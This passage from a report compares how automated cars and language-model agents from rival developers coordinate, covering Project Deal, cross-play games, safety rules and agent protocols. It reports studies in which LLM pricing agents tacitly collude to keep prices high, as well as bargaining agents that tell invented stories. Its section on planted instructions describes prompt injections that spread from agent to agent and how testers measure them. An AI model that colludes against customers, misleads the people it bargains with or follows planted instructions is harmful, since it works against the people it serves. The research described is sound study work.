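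People and models can have the same trouble with each other. *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (Jones, Lombardi and colleagues, 2026) describes a game in which pairs of players described pictures to each other. Their descriptions became shorter and more accurate over the game when both players were people or both were models, but not when a person played with a model.

### Bargaining on behalf of real people

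Two agents can understand each other perfectly and still reach a deal that favours one of them. Exploitation is harder to see in a negotiation than on a road, because haggling always involves some concessions. In *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), a buyer agent and a seller agent negotiate over real consumer products. A tester can keep the product and instructions the same, change the model on one side, and compare the resulting prices.

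Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) made this kind of comparison with people's own belongings. In December 2025, 69 employees each received a budget of $100. Claude interviewed them about what they wanted to buy and sell, and agents then posted offers, haggled and closed deals for a week without consulting anyone. Anthropic ran four copies of the market at once. In two, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of being represented instead by Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model.

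People with Haiku completed about two fewer deals than people with Opus. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. Each difference is about an eighth of the average price of $20.05. Some differences were much larger. The same broken folding bicycle, with the same buyer and seller, sold for $65 when Opus was the selling agent and $38 when Haiku was.

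The people Haiku represented hardly noticed their disadvantage. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, people rated Opus's deals 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about a third of the time. People ranked the four markets after seeing the results of all of them, but without knowing which model had represented them in each. They may have cared more about which items they got than about a few dollars.

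Anthropic carried out only the deals from one of the all-Opus markets, where agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. The price differences in the mixed markets came from real negotiations, but participants never had to pay them, so nobody lost money to a stronger model.

The trial gives good evidence that a more capable model bargains better, since Anthropic assigned the models at random and compared the same items. It gives weaker evidence that Opus sellers exploited Haiku buyers' concessions. Opus sellers received $24.18 on average from Haiku buyers and $18.63 from Opus buyers, but those averages cover different items, which may explain some of the gap. Because both models came from Anthropic, the trial does not show how agents from different developers bargain with each other.

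Testers can put agents from different developers together in Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), an open-source simulated market where agents for customers and businesses search, make enquiries, negotiate and pay. They can measure how much customers and businesses gain, and check whether agents fall for manipulation or favour some options unfairly. The customers are simulated, so these tests cannot show whether a real person would notice a bad deal.

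### High prices without an agreement

Sellers' agents can collude to keep prices high without exchanging messages, if each learns that undercutting the others will lead to lower prices for all. Whether mixing different agents prevents this depends on how the agents differ.

In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) had agents based on DeepSeek-R1 repeatedly set prices in a simulated market. The researchers compared these prices with the competitive level, at which no seller could gain by changing only its own price.

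| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two agents told to value long-run profit | 22% |
| One long-run and one short-run agent | 10% |
| One agent with more market data than the other | 7% |
| One larger and one smaller model, both long-run | 21% |
| Three long-run agents | 36% |
| Four long-run agents | 11% |
| Five long-run agents | 3% |

Different goals and unequal information brought the high prices down, while a difference in model size barely changed them. The smaller model tended to follow the larger one's prices. Keppo and colleagues also paired a language model with an older kind of learning program, and prices stayed only 2% to 8% above the competitive level.

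Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, tested rival developers directly. Four sellers set prices 200 times, each seeing everyone's last 20 prices but not the formula for demand. Their instructions were to maximise long-run profit and did not mention cooperation. Each seller ran on one of four inexpensive models: Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 nano or a DeepSeek model. Lee ran each combination 20 times and measured the result by

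collusion index = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

The index is 0 if sellers earn what they would under competition and 1 if they earn as much as a perfect cartel. The competitive price was 1.33 and the cartel price 2.05. A seller in this market can profit by undercutting high prices. If one seller charges 1.50 while the other three charge 2.05, its profit rises from 0.20 to 0.34, and each rival's falls to 0.08.

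| Models in the market | Average price | Collusion index | Runs that settled, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude only | 1.91 | 0.79 | 19 |
| Gemini only | 2.29 | 0.72 | 19 |
| DeepSeek only | 1.51 | 0.24 | 14 |
| GPT only | 2.62 | −0.15 | 0 |
| Gemini and Claude | 2.08 | 0.92 | 20 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek | 1.82 | 0.73 | 14 |
| Claude and DeepSeek | 1.56 | 0.33 | 16 |
| Gemini and GPT | 2.06 | 0.35 | 1 |
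| Claude and GPT | 1.55 | −0.04 | 3 |
| GPT and DeepSeek | 1.55 | −0.11 | 2 |
| All four | 1.41 | 0.02 | 5 |

Buying pricing software from different developers does not guarantee competition. Across all the combinations, mixed markets were not significantly less collusive than single-model ones, and mixing Gemini with Claude produced the highest collusion index of all. With one seller per developer, the average price was close to the competitive level, but in three of the 20 runs profits still ended near the cartel level.

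A low index can also mislead. In the GPT-only market, profits were low because prices had drifted so high that customers stopped buying. Those customers were worse off than they would have been under a cartel, and a regulator who looked only at profits would have seen no collusion.

Lee thinks the opening price explains much of the pattern. Gemini always started at 3.00 and Claude at 2.50. Both lowered their prices for about 30 rounds and then mostly stopped reacting, so the market stayed at the price it had reached. GPT kept adjusting, and two GPT sellers out of four were enough to prevent most markets from settling. The explanation fits the recorded prices, but the evidence for individual mixtures is uncertain. Only the market with all four models differs significantly from single-model markets after correcting for the number of comparisons.

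In markets of Gemini and DeepSeek sellers, Gemini charged more on average (1.85 against 1.79) but profited less, with a profit index of 0.59 against DeepSeek's 0.87. Gemini was open to exploitation because, after the early rounds, it responded to a new undercut by lowering its own price only 22% of the time. Both agents profited at their customers' expense, and even Gemini earned far more than it would have under competition, much like the fleet that kept some cars off the bridge.

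Lee also describes an experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues in which pairs of sellers chose quantities instead of prices. Pairs with models from different developers colluded about as much as pairs that used the same model. Given these experiments, a regulator has little reason to treat a mixture of developers as a safeguard by itself.

### When the prompt or the model changes

A driver can change a few of a car's settings, such as the following gap, but almost any change to a language-model agent's *prompt*, the instructions and other text it receives, can change its behavior. Some of the largest measured effects come from changes that should not matter. When Hayler and colleagues told GPT-5.2 that it was playing Cat & Dog with an identical copy of itself, it removed the wall about 5% of the time instead of 75%. It seemed to assume that a copy would share its convention, but the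 copies did not reliably do so. Renaming the signals "red" and "blue", or translating the rules into German, also changed several models' choices, although the payoffs were the same.

Prompts can also improve coordination. Hayler and colleagues used a short set of principles to tell agents to avoid any signal or division of roles that they could just as well reverse. With these principles in every prompt, the average score when Cat & Dog programs from different developers played together rose from −0.5 to 4.5. When four newer or current models played move by move, every pairing scored 5. Aharon and colleagues got a similar improvement on their questions by asking a mix of models for the answer most culturally relevant to people.

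The principles worsened results in other games. In a ten-round game where agents had time to develop a convention, copies of Grok 4.1 Fast scored 96 out of 100 without the principles. With them, the copies took the safe option every time and scored 50. The rule against arbitrary roles also worked poorly in a game where two agents had to cross a weak bridge one after the other. The share of failures rose from 14% to 30% because each agent waited for the other to go first.

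Some participants in Project Deal asked for aggressive agents, but Anthropic found that this had no significant effect on sales or prices after adjusting for the higher asking prices those participants had set. Evidence on telling agents not to collude is mixed. Keppo and colleagues found that GPT-5 mini responded to such an instruction, but a ban in the prompt did not reduce collusion in the experiment Lee describes. An assessor cannot rely on an instruction until someone has tested it on the same model and task.

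A developer's new model can reverse an earlier result. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol removed the wall in only 6% to 11% of games, depending on how much reasoning it used. Google's models changed in the opposite direction. Gemini 3 Pro had favoured its own light signal, but Gemini 3.1 Pro's scores imply that it removed the wall in all 20 of its games as Alice. The reasoning setting can also change how a single version behaves. Claude Opus 5 never removed the wall at its lowest setting but did so 74% of the time at its highest.

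These were announced versions, but a developer can also change a model without changing its name. Lee ran each combination in two batches, on September 16 and 17, 2026, and could not rule out such a change between them. For the combination of Gemini and GPT, the average index rose from 0.05 on the first day to 0.65 on the second. This is weak evidence of an update, because with 11 combinations, chance would produce at least one difference as striking as this about 11% of the time, and neither model's own market changed significantly. It is still a problem that an outside tester had no way to tell whether a model had changed.

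Updates make a cross-play table laborious to maintain. Ten agents tested in both orders fill 100 cells, and a new version of one agent makes 19 of them out of date. Sometimes the old version is no longer available for comparison. xAI had withdrawn Grok 4.1 Fast by the time Hayler and colleagues ran a follow-up test, so they had to repeat the whole comparison with Grok 4.5.

### Persuasion and planted instructions

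An automated car mostly measures the vehicles around it, and even trucks in a platoon exchange only fixed items such as speed and position. A language-model agent reads free text from a party that may be trying to mislead it. The text can contain false claims, emotional appeals or *prompt injections*, which are instructions written to look as if they came from the agent's owner.

Project Deal contained mild examples of the first two, although nobody was attacking anyone. One employee asked for an agent that talked like a cowboy down on his luck. It told a story about worn-out boots while bargaining the folding bicycle down from $75 to $65, though the seller's agent might have accepted $65 without the story. Another agent said its reply was late because it had been busy moving house. Anthropic warns that businesses would have stronger motives than colleagues do to manipulate agents or plant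 instructions.

Planted instructions can also spread, and Minegishi and colleagues cite research in which a malicious prompt copied itself from agent to agent. Ashery and colleagues point out that an attacker could use planted instructions to create the committed minority that changes a group's convention. If one committed agent in 48 is enough, the attacker would need to compromise very few agents.

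A tester can measure this weakness much as they would measure an agent's gain, by running the same purchase repeatedly, sometimes with an ordinary message from the seller and sometimes with a manipulative one. The tester counts how often the buying agent pays more, reveals its spending limit or does something its owner did not ask for. Each pair of models needs its own test, because an agent that ignores a planted instruction from one seller may still follow it when another seller words it differently.

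## Agreeing on rules and messages between competing developers

Testing against a common rule takes less work than cross-play, because each developer can test its own agent without everyone else's. But a rule helps only with the failures it covers, and every developer gives something up to agree on one.

The table lists what developers could agree on, from least to most demanding.

| Agreement | Failure it addresses | Main cost |
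|---|---|---|
| Limits on each agent's behaviour | Harm that one agent could have avoided by itself | Slower, more cautious agents |
| Assumptions about others | Agents that are safe only if others behave as expected | Developers have to disclose and defend their assumptions |
| Shared messages | Late or wrong guesses about what another agent is doing | Equipment, security and years of standards work |
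| Negotiated manoeuvres | Deadlocks and clashes over who goes first | Agents have to keep promises when circumstances change |
| Tests before release | Mismatches that the written rules missed | Time, and access to competitors' products |

### A limit on following distance

The best-known set of limits for vehicles is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), from the driver-assistance company Mobileye. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, wanted to define the minimum requirements for every self-driving car. A maker can keep its driving policy secret as long as the car stays within these limits.

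For a car that follows another, RSS assumes the worst. The car ahead brakes as hard as it can, and the follower accelerates for its whole response time before it starts to brake. The shortest gap that still prevents a collision is

gap = v × ρ + a × ρ² / 2 + (v + a × ρ)² / (2b) − v_lead² / (2B)

Here v is the follower's speed, ρ its response time, a its maximum acceleration during that time, and b the minimum braking it will apply afterwards. v_lead is the speed of the car ahead, and B is that car's maximum braking. The first two terms give the distance the follower covers before it brakes, and the third gives its braking distance. The last term subtracts the braking distance of the car ahead. If the result is negative, the minimum gap is zero.

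Suppose both cars travel at 30 metres per second, with ρ = 0.5 seconds, a = 2, b = 6 and B = 8 metres per second squared. The follower covers 15 metres before braking and 80 while braking, and the car ahead stops in 56, so the minimum gap is 39 metres, or 1.3 seconds. If the follower is guaranteed to brake at only 4 metres per second squared, the gap rises to 79 metres. A lane of 5-metre cars with that gap carries about 1,280 vehicles an hour, compared with 2,450 with the 39-metre gap.

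*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) gives a computer-checked proof that the RSS model is safe and optimal for movement along the lane, but the proof does not cover worn brakes or missed detections. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) describes RSS as rules that would lead to zero accidents if all cars followed them. Human drivers don't, so in mixed traffic a car using RSS can avoid causing a crash but may still be hit by another driver. The same paper points out that the line between assertive and aggressive driving depends on what a society accepts. Engineers therefore can't settle the values of b and B by calculation alone.

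RSS does little for the other problems of mixed traffic. If a car follows at exactly the minimum gap and the car ahead slows slightly, the gap becomes too short, and RSS requires the follower to brake at b or harder. That would turn a small drop in speed into a large one. A sensible driving policy keeps some extra room, but RSS does not specify how much. RSS also allows two cars that meet in a narrow street to wait for each other indefinitely.

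### Assumptions about other road users

Two makers can both follow RSS but assume different values in its formula. Suppose one maker assumes that the car ahead never brakes harder than 6 metres per second squared, instead of 8. In the example with b = 6, its minimum gap falls from 39 metres to 20. If the car ahead then brakes at 8, the follower hits it about three seconds later at a relative speed of 36 km/h.

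In 2022 the engineering association IEEE published IEEE 2846, a standard that addresses this kind of disagreement. For a set of common driving scenarios, it lists the minimum assumptions that a maker's safety model has to include about what other road users might reasonably do. For a vehicle following another, for example, the model has to include a limit on how hard the vehicle ahead will brake. The standard leaves the values to makers and regulators, so two makers that follow it can still assume different braking limits.

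That is still useful to an assessor, who can ask each maker for its list and compare the lists. The comparison costs much less than a track test, and it could show that one maker's car does something another maker has assumed no car will do. One possible example is a robotaxi that stops in a traffic lane when it loses its data connection.

### From sharing a position to negotiating a merge

Cars that exchange messages can replace some of these assumptions with facts. SAE J3216, a set of definitions from the American engineering society SAE, divides cooperation between vehicles into four classes:

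- **Status-sharing:** a car broadcasts where it is and what it detects.
- **Intent-sharing:** it also broadcasts what it plans to do.
- **Agreement-seeking:** cars exchange proposals and settle on a joint plan.
- **Prescriptive:** a car follows directions from an authorised sender, such as a road operator clearing a lane for an ambulance.

J3216 defines vocabulary but does not specify messages. A separate SAE document, J2945/6, covers CACC and platooning. Truck makers in the ENSEMBLE project developed common messages for their platoon.

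In Europe, the standards body ETSI has worked on messages for coordinating manoeuvres. In one design from European research, each car broadcasts the path it plans to take and, if it needs cooperation, a path it would prefer. Suppose a car on a slip road plans to stop at the end of the lane but would prefer to merge ahead of a lorry. If the lorry can make room, it slows and broadcasts its new plan. This leaves the car's preferred path clear, so the car merges. If no vehicle responds, the car stops as planned, so a lost message causes a delay rather than a crash.

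This design could prevent many clashes over who goes first, since the cars no longer have to predict what other vehicles will do. But the lorry is not required to make room. A maker whose vehicles accept every request would lose time to makers whose vehicles only send requests, just as cautious cars can already lose time to others without radio. An agreement on messages therefore also needs a rule for when a vehicle should accept a request.

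Only the least demanding class is in ordinary use. Since the eighth-generation Golf, for example, Volkswagen has sold cars that broadcast their status. Negotiated manoeuvres have largely stayed in research projects and demonstrations, although Mobileye builds RSS into its own driving systems.

Regulators have not filled the gap. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426*, the EU's 2022 rule for approving fully automated vehicles, left out a common data format for platoons that mix brands because the standards work was unfinished. In May 2026, the United Nations group that drafts rules on automated driving listed connectivity and signals to other road users among the topics missing from the first version of its rules, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules.

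### What vehicle rules require in 2026

The United Nations' vehicle standards forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving on June 24, 2026. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), a maker must run an audited safety management system, prove its test methods are credible, monitor its vehicles in use and fit them with a data recorder. The vehicles must drive at least as well as a competent human.

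The forum adopted two texts because its members belong to two treaties. One text is a global technical regulation under a 1998 agreement whose members include the United States. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that each member is expected to start bringing such a regulation into its own law and to give written notice if it finds that it can't. The other text is UN Regulation 185, under a 1958 agreement whose members recognise one another's approvals.

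Regulation 185 is not yet in force, although UN News expected the rules to take effect within about a month. According to a July 30 treaty notice from the United Nations (2026), it counts as adopted after six months unless more than a fifth of the members object, so the earliest date is late January 2027.

The new rules centre on the *safety case*, a structured argument, with evidence, that the vehicle is free of unreasonable risk. The law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that the draft required driving that does not cause a collision but set no numerical performance limits and required no particular technology. In March, Japan's representative similarly described the drafts as relying more on safety management, safety cases and monitoring than on strict tests with pass marks, according to session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments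 introduced in the draft a new United Nations*.

Countries will apply the rules differently. The United States will almost certainly not copy the text into its own regulations, according to Sidley. China's representative told a UN meeting that the country had based a national rule on the draft but added more detailed provisions, GlobalAutoRegs reports. Rules also vary within the United States. Axios' *Robotaxi growth meets a regulatory maze* reports that Congress has passed no law on automated vehicles, California and Texas have adopted formal policies, and bills have failed in at least seven other states.

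### Whether any rule limits growing waves

Ciuffo and colleagues wanted regulators to require string stability of every automated system that makers put on the market, not only ACC. They observed that vehicle rules usually don't cover effects on traffic. ACC had to meet no legal requirements before going on sale, because it counts as a comfort feature and the driver remains responsible.

UN Regulation 157 comes closest to what they asked for. It covers automated lane keeping, in which the car drives itself within its lane and prompts the driver to take over when necessary. In 2021 a working group was preparing to raise the system's top speed to 130 km/h, and its plans included smooth driving that avoids causing string instability (GlobalAutoRegs, *UN R157*, 2021).

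The amended regulation from UNECE, the UN commission that hosts the forum, defines string instability much as engineers do. After another vehicle cuts in or brakes ahead, the car must restore its gap without harsh braking, using "strategies aiming to address significant string instability". But neither this requirement nor the track test for following another vehicle limits the gain. The test checks whether the car keeps and restores its distance and avoids a collision.

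The same regulation is exact about crashes. If a slower car cuts in at a steady speed and its sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds, the automated car has to avoid hitting it whenever the time to collision is more than

speed difference / (2 × 6) + 0.35 seconds

Regulators have been able to agree on a numerical limit for avoiding collisions. At a speed difference of 10 metres per second, the limit is 1.18 seconds, so the automated car has to cope with any car that cuts in more than about 12 metres ahead.

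The regulation also sets minimum gaps, which help with stability but do not guarantee it. For cars, the minimum time gap rises from 1.1 seconds at 10 km/h to 1.6 seconds at 60 km/h. Stability depends on how fast the target gap grows with speed. Just below 60 km/h, the minimum gap grows by 2.2 metres for each extra metre per second, so T in the no-delay condition is 2.2 seconds, not 1.6. With k1 and k2 both 0.2, a car that kept exactly to the minimum would score 1.85 at that speed and 1.15 at 30 km/h. Both are below the required 2, so the car would enlarge slow waves even though its target gap was legal.

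Adding a gain limit would require little extra testing. In the existing test, the car follows a leader whose speed varies, for example along a recorded speed profile. An engineer who logs both cars' speeds could calculate the gain from the same run. The regulator would have to specify the speed, the gap setting and the periods of the waves, since the gain depends on all three.

Other rules are vaguer. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) covers systems that steer and control speed while the driver supervises. Under it, the system "shall aim to avoid disruption to the flow of traffic". The regulation uses "shall aim to" for requirements that the system may not always be able to meet. A maker can satisfy its rule on following distance by telling the driver, when the system is first switched on during a trip, that the gap setting is below 2 seconds. GlobalAutoRegs' *DCAS* lists a proposal for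 string-stability requirements for these systems, so at least one participant wanted the rules to go further.

The 2022 version of the EU rule for fully automated vehicles requires stable driving that avoids disrupting traffic, but again sets no number. The draft of Regulation 185 has a paragraph on unreasonable disruption. Under a British proposal for guidance, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), a car may still join from a slip road or wait to turn, even if others have to adjust their speed. An assessor would have to decide whether enlarging every dip by 10% counts as unreasonable. So regulators have taken up Ciuffo and colleagues' idea, but not as a measurable requirement.

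### Whether any rule tests cars against each other

None of these provisions requires a test against another maker's driving policy. In Regulation 157's track tests, the other vehicle is an ordinary production model, a soft dummy or a robot platform, and the tester decides how it moves even if a competitor made it. In one lane-change test, another vehicle moves into the same space as the automated car, creating a conflict like those in the narrow street. That vehicle doesn't respond with a policy of its own, so the test can show that the car backs off safely but not that two such cars would ever settle who goes first.

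The new UN rules leave more room for such tests. The European Commission proposed guidance that testing should cover a broad range of real behaviour by other road users, according to GlobalAutoRegs. In a city with three robotaxi fleets, a strict assessor of one fleet could take that to include the other two. The makers would then have to lend each other cars or simulated copies of their driving policies, and they have good commercial reasons not to. A neutral test centre could test the companies' cars or policies together and publish only the results.

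### What agent protocols specify

Language-model agents have developed in nearly the opposite order. Their developers agreed on message formats early but have few common limits on behaviour.

The *Model Context Protocol* (MCP), which Anthropic released in November 2024, connects an agent to tools and data. A program called a server provides access to them, for example to a company's stock records. The server sends the agent a list of tools, each with a name, a description in plain language and a definition of the inputs it accepts. The agent picks a tool, sends inputs that match the definition and receives the result. A developer can therefore connect a tool once and use it with models from several companies.

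The *Agent2Agent* protocol (A2A), which Google released in April 2025, connects agents to each other. Suppose a purchasing agent wants a quote for 100 pumps:

1. It reads the supplier's *agent card*, a published file that lists what the supplier's agent can do, where to reach it and how to log in.
2. It sends a message, and the supplier's agent opens a task with its own number.
3. The task moves through fixed states. If the supplier's agent needs a delivery date, it marks the task "input required".
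4. When the work is finished, the supplier's agent marks the task "completed" and returns the quote.

Neither agent reveals its instructions, memory or model. This protects trade secrets, much as the truck makers kept their controllers private, and it lets each company replace its model without changing the connection.

A fixed format prevents some misunderstandings. If a tool's definition had separate fields for row and column, the two Grok agents in the maze could not have confused them. But a field called "quantity" can still mean pumps to one agent and boxes of pumps to another. The protocols also leave larger questions to the companies that use them:

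- **Priority:** if two buyers' agents ask for the last 100 pumps, A2A has no rule for who gets them.
- **Commitment:** a completed task does not establish whether the quote is binding, how long it lasts or what happens if one side withdraws.
- **Identity:** a login can prove which company runs an agent, but not which model or version is answering or how much its owner has authorised it to spend.
- **Liability:** neither protocol determines who pays when an agent orders the wrong thing.

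Some of this is deliberate, since a message format that also served as a contract would suit fewer uses. Developers can build other agreements on top of the format. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, adds signed records of what a user authorised an agent to buy. Courts can also settle some cases under existing law. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada liable for wrong information that its website chatbot gave a passenger.

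Developers probably need to agree first on who goes first and when a commitment is binding, because a court can assign blame afterwards but can't stop two agents from waiting for each other. A simple rule would attach an expiry time to each offer and give the goods to the first buyer whose signed acceptance arrives. This would favour the fastest agent, which may be unfair, but both sides would know in advance how the order is decided.

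### Adoption and its effect on coordination

Agent protocols spread much faster than vehicle messages. OpenAI and Google adopted MCP within months of its release. Anthropic counted more than 10,000 active public MCP servers when it handed the protocol to a foundation under the Linux Foundation in December 2025. More than 100 companies supported A2A when Google gave it to the Linux Foundation in June 2025. Developers can add a protocol with a software update, whereas a carmaker has to fit a radio and wait years for enough other cars to have one.

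These figures count servers and supporters and don't measure how often encounters succeed. No published study seems to compare how well agents from different developers coordinate with and without a common protocol. A tester could make this comparison by repeating a cross-play game with free text, with a fixed message format, and with a fixed format plus a priority rule. The results in Cat & Dog suggest the rule would matter more than the format, since the agents there had no trouble sending a signal.

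Shared messages also create a new way to plant instructions in an agent, because the agent reads the tool descriptions that a server sends. An agent often has no independent way to check a supplier's statement, whereas a truck can check a message against its radar.

| Agreement | Vehicles | Language-model agents |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on behaviour | Traffic law, UN rules, RSS at some makers | Mostly each developer's own policy |
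| Assumptions about others | IEEE 2846, without values | No widely used standard |
| Shared messages | Standardised, but few cars use them | MCP and A2A, widely supported |
| Negotiated outcomes | Research and demonstrations | Free-text bargaining, with few common rules |
| Tests against competitors | Not required by the UN and EU provisions above | Research only |

### The arguments over common rules

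UNECE argues for common rules mainly on the grounds that separate national approaches would fragment the market. It told UN News that one framework gives makers clarity and lets them sell safe vehicles in many countries. The carmakers' international association, OICA, welcomed the result and asked for more harmonisation. Ciuffo and colleagues base their case on effects on other people. If every maker has to meet the same limit, none loses customers by building cars that damp traffic waves for the drivers behind.

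Critics worry that detailed rules freeze a design. A bill in New Jersey would require cameras plus at least two other kinds of sensor, which Axios says would effectively ban Tesla's camera-only robotaxis. Such a law would regulate equipment instead of results. The UN rules avoid this by leaving the technology open, but they also allow two makers to pass with safety cases that rest on different assumptions about each other's vehicles.

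Slow revision can also freeze a rule. The UN drafting group has asked for a mandate to amend the new rules, with final drafts due by January 2029, according to GlobalAutoRegs. AI agents change far too quickly for that timetable. *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), a statement by the international motoring federation FIA, calls the rules the beginning of an evolving framework, not a final verdict on the technology.

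Rules can also favour particular companies. Axios reports that Uber, which has its own plans for automated vehicles, wants to keep Waymo from getting too far ahead and is pushing for laws that require networks to include human drivers. Bill Davis, a Teamsters union leader, accuses technology companies of pressing cities to change their laws at drivers' expense. Both sides are defending their own interests, but that doesn't make either wrong about safety. Even a neutral rule can help large firms, because an audited safety management system costs a small maker nearly as much as a big one, and the small maker has fewer cars to spread the cost over.

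The last objection is that if a common rule is wrong, every maker that follows it makes the same mistake. If every maker took 8 metres per second squared as the hardest possible braking, all their minimum gaps would be too short behind a new car that could brake at 10. Shared software carries the same risk. In July 2025 the security company JFrog reported a critical flaw in mcp-remote, a popular add-on for connecting to MCP servers, that let a malicious server run commands on a user's computer. The flaw was in the add-on, not in the protocol, so companies that had written their own connector did not have it.

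Developers can reduce this risk by sharing the rule but not the code. Their separate versions will sometimes apply the rule differently, as the truck makers' did when a truck joined the platoon, so developers need to test them against one another before release. For safety limits such as the hardest expected braking, it makes sense for a regulator to set a minimum standard and let makers be more careful. But a convention such as who goes first has to be the same for everyone, because extra caution by one side can bring back the deadlock.
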